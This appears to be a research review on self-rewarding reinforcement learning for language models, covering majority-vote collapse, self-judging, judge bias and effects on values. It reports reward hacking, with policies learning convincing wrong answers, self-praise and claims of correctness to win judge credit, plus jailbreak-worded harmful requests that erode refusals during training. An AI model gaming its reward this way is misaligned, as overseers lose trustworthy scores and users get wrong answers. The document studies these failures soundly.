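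The drift is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the GRPO update, but with three samples per group, GRPO's drift has the same shape, multiplied by √2.

### When a shared push grows

The drift is zero at p = 0.5, rises to a maximum of about 0.096 at p = 0.79, then falls back towards zero as the answer becomes certain. This shape determines what happens to a small push on all problems at once.

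Suppose half the problems favour plus with p = 0.60 and half favour minus with p = 0.40. Their drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in any shared parameter. If noise then raises p to 0.62 and 0.42, the drifts become +0.057 and −0.039. The positive drift is now larger than the negative one, so the shared parameter moves further towards plus.

If the problems had started at 0.90 and 0.10, a similar shift to 0.91 and 0.11 would give drifts of +0.067 and −0.076. The net effect would then be to undo the shift. In general, a shared push grows where the slope of F is positive:

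dF/dz = p(1 − p) · [½ − 6(p − ½)²] > 0

This holds for p between about 0.21 and 0.79, or equivalently |z| < ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317. A push shared across problems is amplified where the model is undecided and damped where it is confident.

### The critical number of problems

Whether the push grows enough to change the answers depends on how long the problems remain undecided. Ding gives each problem i its own parameter u_i and adds one shared parameter v:

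z_i = u_i + λv

The coupling λ is the strength with which v moves each problem. If N is the number of problems, η the step size and t the number of updates, the average motion is

dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all problems. The first term shrinks as N grows because each problem supplies only 1/N of the training. The second doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to v.

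Suppose again that the problems are evenly split, and let a be the size of each problem's log-odds. To a first approximation, a and a small shared shift w change at the rates

da/dt = (η/N) · F(a)

dw/dt = ηλ² · F′(a) · w

where F′ is the slope of F with respect to z. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. Integrating from the initial confidence a₀ to the edge of the undecided range then shows that w grows by a factor of

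exp(λ²NG), with G = ln[F* / F(a₀)]

where F* ≈ 0.096 is the maximum drift. If sampling noise starts the shift at a size δ, the minority problems flip to the shared answer once δ · exp(λ²NG) is about 1. This gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, while the shared push grows at the same speed. For λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62% on each problem, the push grows 1.7-fold with 100 problems, 13-fold with 500 and about 170-fold with 1,000. Higher initial confidence raises the critical number of problems because it gives the push less time to grow, while stronger coupling lowers that number.

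### How well the theory works

Ding simulated this model with real sampling and voting. At λ = 0.1 and 62% confidence, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the self-reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. Raising the initial confidence from 54% to 75% raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740. When initial confidence was above 79% on every problem, no answers changed, even after ten times as much training.

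A second test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels and then with its own votes. An ordinary version often collapsed, more often on larger sets. Another version subtracted the network's output when the two halves were swapped, which cancels any change that favours one answer on every input. It never collapsed in 168 runs. With a strong shared bias added back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in a network this small.

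The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network before training and predicted whether most runs in each setting would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of the settings, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions ranked the risk fairly well but usually underestimated it. In one case, G rounded to 0.000, so the theory predicted almost no growth, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason for the errors is that the theory treats how strongly problems affect one another as fixed, but training can change it.

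Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. It worked in the simulation. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced, but the network adopted another rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to about chance. A model can therefore collapse without giving the same answer every time.

Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, but the theory fits several results from such models, including the threshold between 128 and 512 problems and the stability of the easiest third of DAPO. The effect of the number of rollouts is less clear. In Ding's simulations, using more rollouts per problem raised the critical number of problems, from about 550 with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16. In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with eight. On the small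 AMC set, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was steadier when they increased the number from 16 to 64. More rollouts may make training safer on small sets and speed up collapse on large ones, but no experiment has separated these effects.

### A model that keeps updating

A deployed model that learns from every user's questions has no fixed training set. Most questions appear once, so the model has little chance to settle on an answer to one before the next arrives. In Ding's equations, this corresponds to a very large N. Each problem's drift almost disappears, while the shared push continues to grow as long as the model is, on average, undecided enough about new questions.

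The shared push can grow even when undecided questions are a minority of the stream. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer 88% of the time on confident questions and 57% of the time on undecided ones. With two possible answers and three samples, the push grows once undecided questions exceed about a quarter of the stream.

Real models also have some protection that this calculation omits. If learning one answer makes the model more confident in its different answers to other questions, it settles on an answer to each question sooner. In Ding's simulations, this effect, when strong enough, prevented collapse at every size tested. How strong it is in a large language model is unknown.

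The stable test-time results are therefore weak evidence that continuous updating is stable. Zuo and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, so no shared bias could pass from one benchmark to the next. Ding suggests training in small chunks, or starting with problems the model is confident about, but hasn't tested either. If the model keeps its updated parameters between chunks, small biases might still add up. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) also warns that repeated updates can reinforce wrong labels and narrow a model's reasoning. Its method takes the vote from a population of models instead of the one being trained, and the paper reports lasting gains over long runs.

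Operators can't detect the collapse from the self-reward, which looks best after it has happened. A sudden rise in KL divergence is a possible warning sign that needs no labels. Shafayat and colleagues also found that a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to identify a stopping point close to peak performance. If the questions changed over time, the sample would have to change too.

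### The collapse step as a measurement

He and colleagues used this collapse to test the starting model. Their Model Collapse Step is the first update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those the true answers would give. At that point, nearly all the model's answers are wrong, and it rewards nearly all of them.

A model should train for longer before collapsing if its confidence better predicts correctness, because the vote then reinforces more right answers. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

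The researchers then measured the training step at which seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed. Models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring this step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

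He and colleagues say the measure needs no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy compares every reward with the correct one. Someone without an answer key would have to detect the collapse another way, such as by a jump in KL divergence.

The evidence also comes from only seven small models, which collapsed either early (steps 14, 19 and 22) or much later (steps 112 to 195). Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. If Ding is right, the collapse step also depends on how undecided the model is and how strongly its problems share parameters. It would then be useful for predicting how well a model will respond to training, but only an indirect measure of whether the model's confidence tracks correctness.

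## Can a model judge its own answers against a stated criterion?

A majority vote rewards only the most common answer, but a judge that checks each response against a stated criterion, such as "is this answer correct?", can also reward a rare one. Suppose a problem asks for a whole number x with x³ + x = 68, and six of eight rollouts answer 5 while two answer 4. The vote picks 5. A judge that substitutes each answer into the equation gets 130 for 5 and 68 for 4, so it rewards only the two correct rollouts. Self-judging can therefore correct a wrong majority if the judge accepts the correct answer more often than the popular one.

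Judging is difficult because the model has no reference answer. It can check the solution to an equation by substitution, but many problems have no such shortcut, so the judge has to solve them again to check an answer. A judge that doesn't do this can go only by how right the answer looks. Training then favours wrong answers that look right, as happened with three of the four judging prompts that Simonds and colleagues tried on Countdown puzzles.

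### Acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, mainly with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then graded every answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. Scores of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones to the same question.

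Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, turning off its thinking mode and having it return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. This produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

To measure accuracy, a program compared each final answer with the dataset's answer. The result never appeared in a prompt or influenced training. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the model accepted as correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while the share that were actually correct went from 0.21 to 0.20.

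The difference between these two shares is the judge–truth gap, which grew from 0.51 to 0.74. About two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the untrained model judged its own work very leniently. Only 28% of the answers it accepted at the start were correct, so most were bad examples to learn from.

The judge might have become more lenient during training, since judge and policy were the same model. To control for this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model grade the wrong answers on a 128-question subset. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and they were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

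A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation in the main experiment therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO. The small gain in accuracy also shows that two short rounds could teach the model little arithmetic under any reward, so the main experiment's flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-judging than its inflated acceptance.

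The failure doesn't always occur. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, served as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs, which differed only in their random seeds, showed no such inflation.

### How large can the gap get?

Two error rates determine the gap. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptances consist of the correct answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong answers that it lets through:

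share accepted = accuracy · (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) · FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) · FPR − accuracy · FNR

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false positive rate of 0.651 and a false negative rate of about 0.036. With these values, the formula gives 0.515 − 0.008 ≈ 0.51, which matches the observed value. Training then raised the false positive rate to about 0.91.

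Since the FPR can't exceed 1 and the last term can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but in this form it only means that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. It becomes a testable prediction when the accuracy before training is used to bound the gap after training, because that assumes training doesn't lower accuracy. The table compares that prediction with the results.

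| Model and task | Accuracy before | Predicted limit | Gap after | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, the model answered most problems correctly once its reasoning was restored, and the gap between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct was small. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

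How often the model fails on a benchmark matters more than the benchmark's difficulty. On the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset, the same model was right 64% of the time when it could reason freely, and the gap before training was only 0.086. Larger size alone did not prevent a large gap. With reasoning suppressed, Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all ended with gaps between 0.53 and 0.64.

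A poor judge can still have a small gap. On GSM-Plus, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap stayed small because there were few of them. This matters for correcting a wrong majority, because even an accurate model gets most of its rollouts wrong on some questions. On those questions the gap can be large, and what the model learns depends on the judge's false positive rate.

### Why other judges accept the same mistakes

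Switching to a different judge did not solve this problem in Zhou's tests. Zhou had several other models grade the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, without any further training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of those written before self-play and 57% of those written after it. For Gemma-3-12B the rate rose from 76% to 92%, and for the larger Qwen3-14B from 57% to 77%. None of these models had supplied the training reward, so the policy had learnt more than how to exploit one judge's quirks.

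Zhou's explanation is that all such judges respond to plausibility. Orderly working and an answer of a reasonable size, for instance, could raise any judge's rating. A change that makes an answer more plausible to one judge therefore tends to make it more plausible to the others.

This also limits what a panel of judges can do. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge alone accepts 50% of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%. Because all three are more likely to accept the plausible answers, they jointly accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that figure rises to 73%.

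Zhou proves that if every judge on a panel becomes certain to accept an answer as it grows more plausible, the panel does too. This holds for any voting rule under which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail. Requiring unanimity makes the panel stricter but gives it no new source of information.

In the experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges had to agree before an answer passed. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Across all three runs, the average after training was 65%. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training in the most favourable run. Most of its failure therefore came from the leniency of each judge, and shared mistakes added about eight points.

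Shared mistakes mattered more in programming. Before any training, three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, 2.4 times as many as they would have if their errors were independent.

Using the maths panel as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

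### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful helped little. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer first and accept the candidate answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the candidate answer was visible the whole time. Both figures come from the 128-question subset.

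The likely reason is anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge's own solution towards it. Other material in a prompt can also anchor a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that including an earlier score in the prompt shifted the grades of seven out of eight models.

A simple bound separates an independent judge from an anchored one. If the judge reaches its own answer without using the candidate, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes exactly the same mistake. Therefore

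FPR ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the candidate got wrong. The Qwen judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, so an independent judge would have an FPR of at most 0.07. The careful prompt's 0.719 is ten times higher. If the judge did try to solve each problem as instructed, the candidate must have influenced its solution.

Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, the false-positive rate was 1.2% before self-play and 1.0% after, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers. When used as a training reward, this blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed essentially flat.

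The size of this success depends on an unusual mismatch between judge and policy. The policy was right only about a fifth of the time because its reasoning was suppressed, while the same model, acting as a judge, could solve nearly every problem. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the blind solver was a Qwen model with reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement there may come from extra reasoning rather than independence.

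When a model judges its answers under the same conditions in which it produces them, the answer it commits to as judge is another rollout. It therefore accepts an answer with a probability equal to the rate at which it gives that answer. This makes the reward equivalent to a vote again, so the update favours the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

A test on code, which involved no training, supports the same conclusion. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, with full reasoning, and checked them with unit tests. Picking programs that the model itself approved produced a gap of 0.588 between its approval rate and the true pass rate. When the model first committed to its own solution, the gap widened to 0.637, because most of those solutions were wrong. With the stronger Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

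The remedy therefore helps most when the judge can solve problems that the policy can't. A single model can serve as both if it gets more time to judge than to answer. Training could then teach it to quickly give answers that it previously needed more time to work out, though Zhou's short runs didn't show such a gain.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A model acting as judge may also prefer a response because the model itself wrote it. Early studies found large effects. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models revise their own work for ten rounds, without changing the models' parameters. They defined self-bias as how far, on average, a model's score for its own output exceeded the true score. For translations from Yoruba, scored on a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The human scores came from one graduate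 student and showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

Some of that growth may not come from favouritism. The procedure kept a revision only if the model's own score went up. If the scores contain random errors, this rule tends to keep revisions with errors that raised their scores, so the average overestimate grows even if the model has no preference for its own output. Reinforcement learning on self-assigned scores selects answers in the same way.

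*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' verdicts with human ones in Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people choose between two responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

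Wataoka and colleagues also found that most of the open models they could examine gave higher grades than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that the model itself would have been likely to write. This usually held whether or not the model had written it, so self-preference may come largely from a preference for familiar text.

A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, knowledge and programming questions with known answers. They showed each of 11 models its own answer next to another model's. Models that solved problems more accurately also judged answers more accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right about 97% of the time.

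On the MATH500 questions that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and the other model got right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Strong models made fewer mistakes than weak ones, but when they were wrong, they preferred their own answers more often. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this preference.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that can't solve a question may also be unable to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them. As a baseline, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.

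The remaining self-preference varied between models. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less likely to choose its own wrong answer than someone else's. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 34%, although this result is based on only 20 questions. Reasoning before the verdict had inconsistent effects, and it seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Another 2026 study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and for two judges that could barely distinguish good work from bad.

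Familiarity is a better-supported explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of responses they hadn't written themselves. Responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from other judges, and controlling for human quality ratings didn't shrink the effect. Also controlling for how predictable the judge found each text cut the estimated effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the earlier result on perplexity. The judges were also inconsistent in general, since swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 55% of cases.

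Favouritism and familiarity affect self-reward differently. All the rollouts in a group come from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own work raises every score equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A preference for familiar text still affects training, because some rollouts are more typical of the model than others. It acts like a confidence score that is part of the judge's score, and it sharpens the policy towards its usual style. These studies all compare responses from different models, so they don't measure how strong the preference is among one model's rollouts.

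The result of Roytburg and colleagues is also less reassuring for self-reward than for benchmarking. Someone who ranks models wants to know whether a judge is more lenient toward its own mistakes than toward other models' mistakes. In a self-reward loop, the model judges only its own answers, so missing an error because it can't solve the problem does as much damage as missing one because of bias toward its own answers.

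### Criteria without a single right answer

Committing to an answer first relies on exact matching, which doesn't work for a medical explanation or an essay. The judge could write its own answer and compare the two, but this would mostly reward similarity to what the model usually writes. It could instead commit to a rubric before reading the response, which Zhou suggests but leaves for later work. The response then couldn't influence the rubric, but plausible wording could still sway the judge when it decides whether the response meets each criterion.

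A rubric written by the model reflects the model's own idea of a good answer. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write a rubric and then an answer, warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria could choose a few that are easy to satisfy. The method therefore also scores answers against separate reference rubrics.

Precise external criteria don't remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the response was their own. Eleven of the 12 judges showed some bias toward their own responses on this instruction-following test, but it was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, self-preference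 shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and about as many judges were unusually harsh on their own responses as were unusually lenient. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The clearest measurements of how training exploits a rubric come from experiments where the judge is a separate model from the one being trained. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged one set of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, judged another. Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge had newly credited and asked three frontier models whether the responses met them.

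With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many.

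The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a stronger judge didn't solve it. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

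Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way the answer might mislead. Adding material therefore raises the score, even when some of it is wrong. The researchers present this as a plausible explanation supported by correlations, and they trained each configuration only once.

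In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself. The judge was again separate from the policy, with Qwen3.5-27B grading the responses of Qwen3-4B. The policy learnt to collect the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the rewarded words after about 116 steps, a rewarded format after 301 and self-praise after 478.

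The order followed how often each feature already appeared in good responses early in training. Rewarding good responses also makes the features that accompany them more likely, and the bonus then drives further increases. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policy never exploited two of the biases, possibly only because it rarely produced the features they rewarded.

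A rubric can also stop distinguishing between responses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses to a prompt earned full credit in 41% of groups late in training, partly because some responses gained credit just by claiming to be correct.

The HealthBench experiment by Ye and colleagues is the main counterexample in which the trained model is its own judge. In preliminary tests, they saw no decline in the model's ability to apply rubrics during training, and grading by GPT-4.1, an outside judge, confirmed the large rise in score. This is evidence against the first of the two problems that Mahmoud and colleagues identify, a judge that gives credit where none is due. It provides little evidence about the second, because GPT-4.1 also graded by rubrics. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to things a response should contain, and the trained model's responses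 became longer and less clear. Only a comparison without the rubric could show whether they were better overall.

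## Does it also strengthen values, habits and social biases?

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, flatter its user or lean towards one political party also depends on strategy weights, so the updates that change how it does maths could change these tendencies too. Few researchers have measured whether they do. The most direct experiment measures refusals after the same majority-vote training used in the maths experiments.

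### Harmful requests among the maths problems

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues trained five small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on AMC maths competition problems, with a vote among 64 responses and no KL penalty. In further runs, the researchers added six harmful requests, worded to get past a model's refusals, for every ten maths problems. They took these requests from three public collections and measured compliance on other requests from the same collections. A separate safety model classified responses as harmful or not.

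Training on maths alone made little difference. Compliance changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. It changed much more when the training data also included harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
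|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies whichever behaviour is dominant at the start. The 12 cases in which the model initially mostly refused fit this conclusion, since compliance fell in 11 and stayed at 1% in the other. But in the three cases in which the model initially mostly complied, compliance rose in one, barely changed in another and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

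Even the one rise, from 82% to 94%, is weak evidence, because measurements of the same untrained model can evidently differ by as much. The model that started at 82% started at 76% on the same collection in the maths-only runs, and Llama-3.2-1B started at 0% in one set of runs and 18% in the other.

### Why refusals win the vote

The researchers' explanation for the weaker effect on compliance also accounts for the exception. Their program treated the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in nearly the same words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Refusals can therefore win the vote even when most responses comply, just as three matching correct answers can beat five scattered wrong ones. Suppose 45 of 64 responses comply and 19 refuse. If 15 of the refusals share an ending and no ending occurs more than six times among the compliant responses,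 the refusals win and the update makes refusing more likely.

More generally, let q be the share of responses that comply, u_c the share of those with the most common compliant ending, and u_r the share of refusals with the most common refusal ending. Refusals win if

(1 − q) · u_r > q · u_c

The vote reinforces the most common ending, which doesn't always come from the most common behaviour. With q = 0.74 and u_r = 0.8, compliance wins only if more than 28% of the compliant responses end the same way. With q = 0.90, the threshold falls to 9%. This may explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B switched to refusing and Llama-3-8B did not, but confirming it would require counting the endings.

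Two smaller experiments support this account. In one, the program recorded a blank answer whenever a response contained no number, so all such responses counted as agreeing. In preliminary runs, this strengthened the shift towards refusal, though not for every model and collection. Compliant answers often contain numbers, such as in a list of steps, so the rule probably favoured refusals. In the other experiment, the researchers gave no reward when the winning answer to a prompt wasn't a number, and the shift towards refusal in Qwen2.5-0.5B disappeared. The change in the models' values therefore depended partly on a rule for reading maths answers.

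Low compliance can also be a sign of damage, because a model that gives the same stock reply to everything will look safe. After training with WildJailbreak requests, Llama-3.2-1B often answered maths problems with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", and its accuracy on AMC was 1.2%. The change in Qwen2.5-0.5B looks more like real refusal, because its maths accuracy was 13.3%, close to the 14.8% it reached when trained without the harmful requests.

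### The cost in maths, and the effect of ordinary instructions

Adding harmful requests reduced the benefit of training for every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on AMC rose from 24.0% to 37.7% when it trained on maths alone, but only to between 32.3% and 36.0% when harmful requests were added. For the Llama models, eight of the nine runs that included harmful requests ended below the untrained model's accuracy. Llama-3-8B rose from 6.5% to 14.0% with maths alone, but fell to zero with the Llama Artifacts requests added.

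The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the extra prompts, but at the stated proportions the models still saw about an eighth fewer maths problems. That difference is too small to explain results below the starting point. In the training logs, models reused the same opening or answer on many unrelated problems, which fits the drift in shared parameters that can make a model collapse.

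In another experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful requests with 50 ordinary instructions. Compliance with JailbreakV-28k requests still rose in all five models. It rose from 4% to 20% in Llama-3.2-3B, from 9% to 22% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 27% to 38% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by two or three points in the other two. Llama-3.2-3B also scored only 16.9% on AMC, compared with 31.5% after training on maths alone.

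Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models earned rewards for following instructions and so became more willing to follow harmful ones. This is doubtful because GRPO scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt, so if they all follow a harmless instruction, the update doesn't directly favour compliance. The increase in harmful compliance is more likely a side effect of other parameter changes. But training on maths alone had no such side effect, so something about the instructions must matter, though it's unclear from the experiment what.

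The researchers also found that someone who deliberately designs inputs for this kind of training can make a model much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Refusals have weakened under other kinds of self-training too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters wrote and solved coding problems, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on planning tasks. All became less safe on standard tests. When the researchers repeated the coding procedure for 200 steps, safety declined gradually throughout. The reward in that procedure was external, because a program checked the code. The result shows that training can erode a model's refusals even when the score is unrelated to them, but it is weak evidence about self-reward in particular.

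### Copying without scoring

Much of the evidence on values comes from a simpler procedure, in which a model trains to imitate text that it or another model wrote, without any scoring of the text. Perfect imitation would leave every probability unchanged, so a trait should grow or shrink only by chance, which matters in small samples. If half of a model's responses show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically differ from half by about nine percentage points.

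In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated imitation amplifies seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for human nature, superstitious optimism and a mystical manner they call "bliss". (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They first trained a model on examples of the trait. In each later cycle, the newest model wrote responses and a fresh copy of the original model learnt to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

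Most traits stayed level or faded. When the models wrote documents instead of conversations, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In conversations, superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples but faded almost completely with 26. None of ten repeats of one such run with new random seeds reproduced the growth. With 250 or 1,000 responses per cycle, the rating for bliss held steady, as expected if chance in small samples had caused most of the growth. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

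Growth was reliable only when DPO trained the model to prefer its latest responses to those of the original model and each cycle continued from the latest parameters. With this setup, superstitious optimism and bliss increased across a wide range of training settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The responses mostly remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When each cycle started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

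The mathematics of DPO can explain the difference. Treat responses with and without the trait as two single responses, and let g be the latest model's log-odds of showing the trait minus the original model's. With preferred responses from the latest model and rejected ones from the original, the DPO optimum adds g/β to the log-odds of the model that the cycle starts from. If training covers a fraction η of that distance and κ = η/β, one cycle gives

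continuing from the latest model: g_new = (1 + κ) · g

restarting from the original: g_new = κ · g

Continuing always widens the gap, while restarting widens it only if κ is greater than 1. Suppose the original model shows a trait 20% of the time, the first round of training raises this to 50%, and κ is 0.5. Over the next three cycles, the trait rises to 67%, 85% and 96% if training continues from the latest model, but falls to 33%, 26% and 23% if it restarts from the original. Roe and colleagues saw growth after restarts in only one configuration, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decreased. Both make each update stronger, which the formula requires for growth after restarts. But the growth stopped after the second cycle, which the formula doesn't explain.

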